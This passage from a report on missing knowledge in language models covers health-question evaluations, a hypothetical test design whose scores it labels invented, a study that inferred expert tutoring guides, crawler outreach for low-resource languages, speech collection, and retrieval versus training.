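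The questions rarely resemble those in a medical exam. One person has dengue and has heard that eating papaya leaves helps. Another says that older women in the family want a newborn breastfed immediately, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A good answer to the second question requires both medical knowledge that is easy to find online and some idea of what a young mother can say to a doctor or a mother-in-law.

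Hamna and colleagues had 23 native speakers rate answers from three models for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and apparent accuracy, and explain their ratings in voice notes. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model that was one of the three tested, rated the same answers. The team wrote no answer key because many of the questions have no single right answer and experts' time is expensive.

The two AI judges' scores correlated more with each other (about 0.40) than with the human raters' scores (about 0.13 for either judge). The AI judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while people marked answers down for missing information, small factual errors and awkward language. In direct comparisons, people preferred the answers of Qwen3, a Chinese model, but GPT-4o picked Sarvam-M's, so a developer who relied on GPT-4o would not have chosen the chatbot people liked best.

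The low correlation is only partly due to the AI judges. Scores bunch near the top, which leaves little variation to compare, and people also disagree with one another. The raters found accuracy hard to judge, so their ratings can't replace an answer key. Samiksha can show that an answer is unhelpful, but not whether the model lacked a fact, failed to recall it or explained it badly.

The choice of writers also limits what the questions can reveal. All 15 were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had been to university. An elderly villager might ask very different questions. The examples the writers received influenced them too, and one about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues had adapted 260 real chatbot questions into each of the three languages, but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the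 original conversation.

### An illustrative test of 100 questions

A test could combine Samiksha's source of questions with the closed-book method of the Wikipedia test. Twenty-five practitioners, including machinists, village cooks and maintenance technicians, could each contribute four questions. For each question, they would first write or record a short note about something they know from work and have never seen in print, then describe a new situation in which the note would help. The situation needs to be new so that a model given the note has to apply it rather than copy a sentence from it.

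Models from four developers answer each of the 100 questions in four conditions: closed-book, closed-book with more reasoning, with web search, and with the note supplied. With eight attempts per condition, this produces 12,800 answers (100 × 4 × 4 × 8). Short answers, such as a quantity or a choice of tool, would keep the grading manageable. Other people who do the same work also answer the questions, without the notes.

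The scores below are invented. They show how the results might separate into groups.

| Number of questions | Closed-book | More reasoning | Web search | Note supplied | Human panel | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5% | 6% | 8% | 93% | 87% | Absent from the web |
| 15 | 6% | 8% | 85% | 94% | 88% | On the web but not learned |
| 25 | 20% | 70% | 88% | 95% | 90% | Failed recall |
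| 15 | 15% | 22% | 20% | 31% | 85% | Weak reasoning |
| 10 | 12% | 13% | 14% | 28% | 30% | Bad question |

The average closed-book score is 11%, which on its own gives no hint that the errors have such different causes.

When knowledge is absent from the web, neither reasoning nor search helps a model much, but a note supplying that knowledge does. A question about cutting a thin brass rod in a single deep pass might have shown this pattern before Karvonen explained the technique online. When a model has stored the knowledge but can't recall it, reasoning raises the score even without search. A question about whether to use a spot drill on a curved surface might show this second pattern.

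A model with weak reasoning still fails when it has the note. It might read that a clamp must leave the hole uncovered and then propose one that covers it. If the question is bad, the panel fails too. This might happen with the question about the stopped chiller, which had two defensible answers.

None of these patterns is conclusive. A low score with search may mean only that the model searched badly. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* tested models with web search and found that failed retrieval caused 38.8% of the errors. Another 32.7% came from sources that were on the right topic but did not answer the question. The models did worst in Hindi and often cited English pages when answering Hindi questions. Someone who reads the practitioner's language should therefore also search for a fact before anyone concludes that it is absent.

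The panel can also fail to answer a good question. For example, people who manage other lakes may not know when to open the gate between two particular lakes in Bengaluru. The tester could show them the note afterward and ask whether the answer is right. Practitioners can share misconceptions, as the nine in the fault-diagnosis test may have, so some answers would need checking on a real machine or in a kitchen.

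Some questions could end up in the wrong group by chance. The tester could reduce this problem by using half of the attempts to sort the questions and the other half to calculate the scores.

To test whether gaps in text cause shared errors, researchers need a second set of questions about well-documented parts of the same trades, which the panel of models gets wrong equally often. Suppose that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 50% of the time on undocumented topics and 30% on documented ones. That would be evidence that missing text makes errors more alike. If both figures were 50%, the cause would more likely be something else, such as similar training methods.

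The tester would have to keep the questions and notes private. Publishing them would put the missing knowledge on the web, and later models could learn it from there.

### Drawing knowledge from experts' decisions

This test requires practitioners to explain what they know, which is often the hardest part. Cho, Funk and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, 2026) tried having a language model infer that knowledge from examples of experts' work.

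The examples came from online mathematics lessons for children in first to fifth grade. Each ended with a pupil's mistake and two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. In one example, a pupil called a five-sided shape an octagon. The novice tutor praised the attempt, then explained that an octagon has eight sides, just as an octopus has eight tentacles.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to write down the steps that expert teachers follow. In a second version, they limited it to three steps, and in a third they gave it no conversations. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

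They then recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. Each person read one of the guides or no guide, then replied to five pupils' mistakes. They excluded people who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the expert teachers' average for the same mistakes.

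| Guide | Novices | Gap from experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

The novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts, and 0.52 points higher than those with the interview guide. Cho and colleagues think this confirms Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell.

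GPT-4o's guide had an advantage of 0.82 points over the interview guide for caring, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide told novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of them opened with a phrase such as "Great job". The interview guide listed encouragement as one of about ten strategies. Expert teachers can explain that they praise a pupil's attempt, so the difference in caring may be due to how the guides were written and not to knowledge the experts couldn't express.

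Much of this advice was already on the web. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using either the guide from the conversations or general tutoring tips from two American college sources. The overall scores did not differ significantly, but the conversation guide scored 0.40 to 0.60 points higher for usefulness, which suggests that the examples contained something specific to teaching mathematics. When GPT-4o could search all 420 available conversations, its guide also scored higher overall than the general tips.

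Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against the ratings of eight experienced tutors. The rank correlation was 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness. No pupils took part, so the study can't show whether the higher-scoring replies would help children learn.

The method may still be useful wherever text records people's decisions but not their reasons, as in machinists' old programs. It requires a capable model, since the older Claude 3 Haiku gained nothing from the same conversations. Skills such as judging dough by touch leave no such text, so recording them requires other methods, like the video and robot data described earlier.

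### Finding pages that crawlers miss

Some knowledge is already online but not in the corpus. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) pointed out that Common Crawl's crawler favors websites that many others link to, so it is less likely to reach the sites of communities with little presence online. In late 2024, Common Crawl introduced its Web Languages Project, which asks speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites. The crawler then uses these sites as additional starting points and follows their links to other pages.

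The project runs mostly on volunteers' time. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). No native speaker had yet checked the lists for 42 languages. Common Crawl's language detector can't recognize some of these languages, including Buginese and Sardinian, so its statistics would not show new pages in them.

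A donated list of 30,000 Arabic websites required much more work. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how ten native speakers spent about four months rating 3,000 sites each for researchers in Qatar. Common Crawl kept 18,200 after removing sites that were poor, unreachable or no longer in Arabic. The original list came from Common Crawl's own earlier archives, so it had found these sites before. But more than half of those that passed the quality checks did not appear in its three latest crawls, and visiting them again could recover a lot of text. As of July 2026, Common Crawl had not used the list in a crawl.

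*AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by the research group Data Science for Social Impact at the University of Pretoria, reports on an African campaign in which 85 people in 19 countries suggested 700 web addresses in 34 languages. The group credits the campaign with adding 343,000 African-language pages to Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl. Compared with the previous crawl, pages in Setswana rose by 279% and pages in Luganda by 160%. Some of the increase might have happened without the campaign.

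Filtering can also remove much of a crawl. In its own checks, the group started with 892,000 pages that might be in African languages and kept 109,062, about one in eight, after requiring two language detectors to agree. Some text is missing only because it was mislabeled, such as Hausa pages labeled as Arabic. A better detector can find more text without a new crawl, and on the CommonLID test, specialized detectors scored about 24 points higher than the largest general-purpose AI models.

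Many languages have little text left to find. Data Science for Social Impact combined its pages with several existing collections and obtained text in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili made up about half of that text, and the 173 languages with the least text together made up 0.1%.

### Recording speech

If people rarely write a language, collectors have to record them speaking it. *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages*, a guide CLEAR Global based on its own recording platform, estimates that around four billion people can't use speech recognition and similar tools because their languages lack the necessary data. A model that can process speech in a language may still handle it much worse than text, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Igbo.

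Funding for African languages is growing. In August 2026, the LINGUA Africa program selected 26 projects that cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages, for use in health, farming and justice. More than 500 million people use these languages, according to *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026).

Speech recordings don't necessarily contain new knowledge. If volunteers read out sentences translated from English, a model can learn to recognize their pronunciation but learns nothing about their lives. A recording of a farmer explaining how to store seed could teach it both the pronunciation and the farming knowledge, but takes longer to make and transcribe. The recipe project's rate of $8.68 per recipe gives some idea of what collectors might pay for such explanations.

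### Training on new data or supplying it with the question

Once somebody has recorded the knowledge, developers can add it to a model's training text or supply it when a user asks a question. Supplying it with the question can work immediately, even with a single document. Training usually takes many documents, and ElephantBench suggests that models often miss an account that few documents mention.

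Cho and colleagues put the guide in GPT-4o's instructions and did no training. The model's replies to pupils scored 0.72 points higher than they did with no guide.

But supplying a document works only if the system finds the right one. The customer with the gummy rye loaf doesn't mention wet harvests, so a search may not find the baker's note. A model that had learned the note in training might connect the gummy loaf to a wet harvest.

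Models can also misuse what they find. Yuan et al. (2026) gave models 1,814 questions, each with nearly ten web passages on average, and the passages contradicted each other on 57.2% of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had considerable difficulty organizing and explaining the different answers. Search also doesn't reliably help models correct a false premise in a question. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that GPT-5 correctly answered only 19% of questions with false premises, close to the score expected from guessing among the six options, while Grok 4 correctly answered 70%. Newer models may do better on both tasks.

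The choice also affects who controls the knowledge. A company can let a model consult its maintenance logs without giving them to the model's developer for training, and a community can correct or withdraw a recording from a database. It is much harder to remove something a model has learned. Training is more useful for the language itself, because a model that can barely read Bodo will struggle with a Bodo document. In the recipe tests, though, detailed background in the prompt partly made up for weak language skills.

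### Testing whether new data removes an error

To find out whether supplying missing knowledge stops a model from making a particular mistake, researchers would have to identify the mistake, collect the knowledge and train two copies of the model that differ only in whether they receive it. Counts of the pages and recordings collected can't show whether the model has stopped making the mistake.

Kandpal and colleagues removed documents to create errors, the reverse of adding documents to correct them. Kamath and colleagues added data, but to improve counting in general rather than to correct a particular mistake. Training AfriqueQwen on African text didn't enable it to explain Igbo customs, which shows why researchers should test for the specific error they want to remove.

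Researchers could use the recipe collection for a small experiment of this kind. They could train one copy of a model on recipes that use the word "jhingi" (ridge gourd) and another on the same number of recipes without it. If only the first copy stopped translating "jhingi" as prawn, including in dishes absent from its training recipes, the new data would have removed the error.
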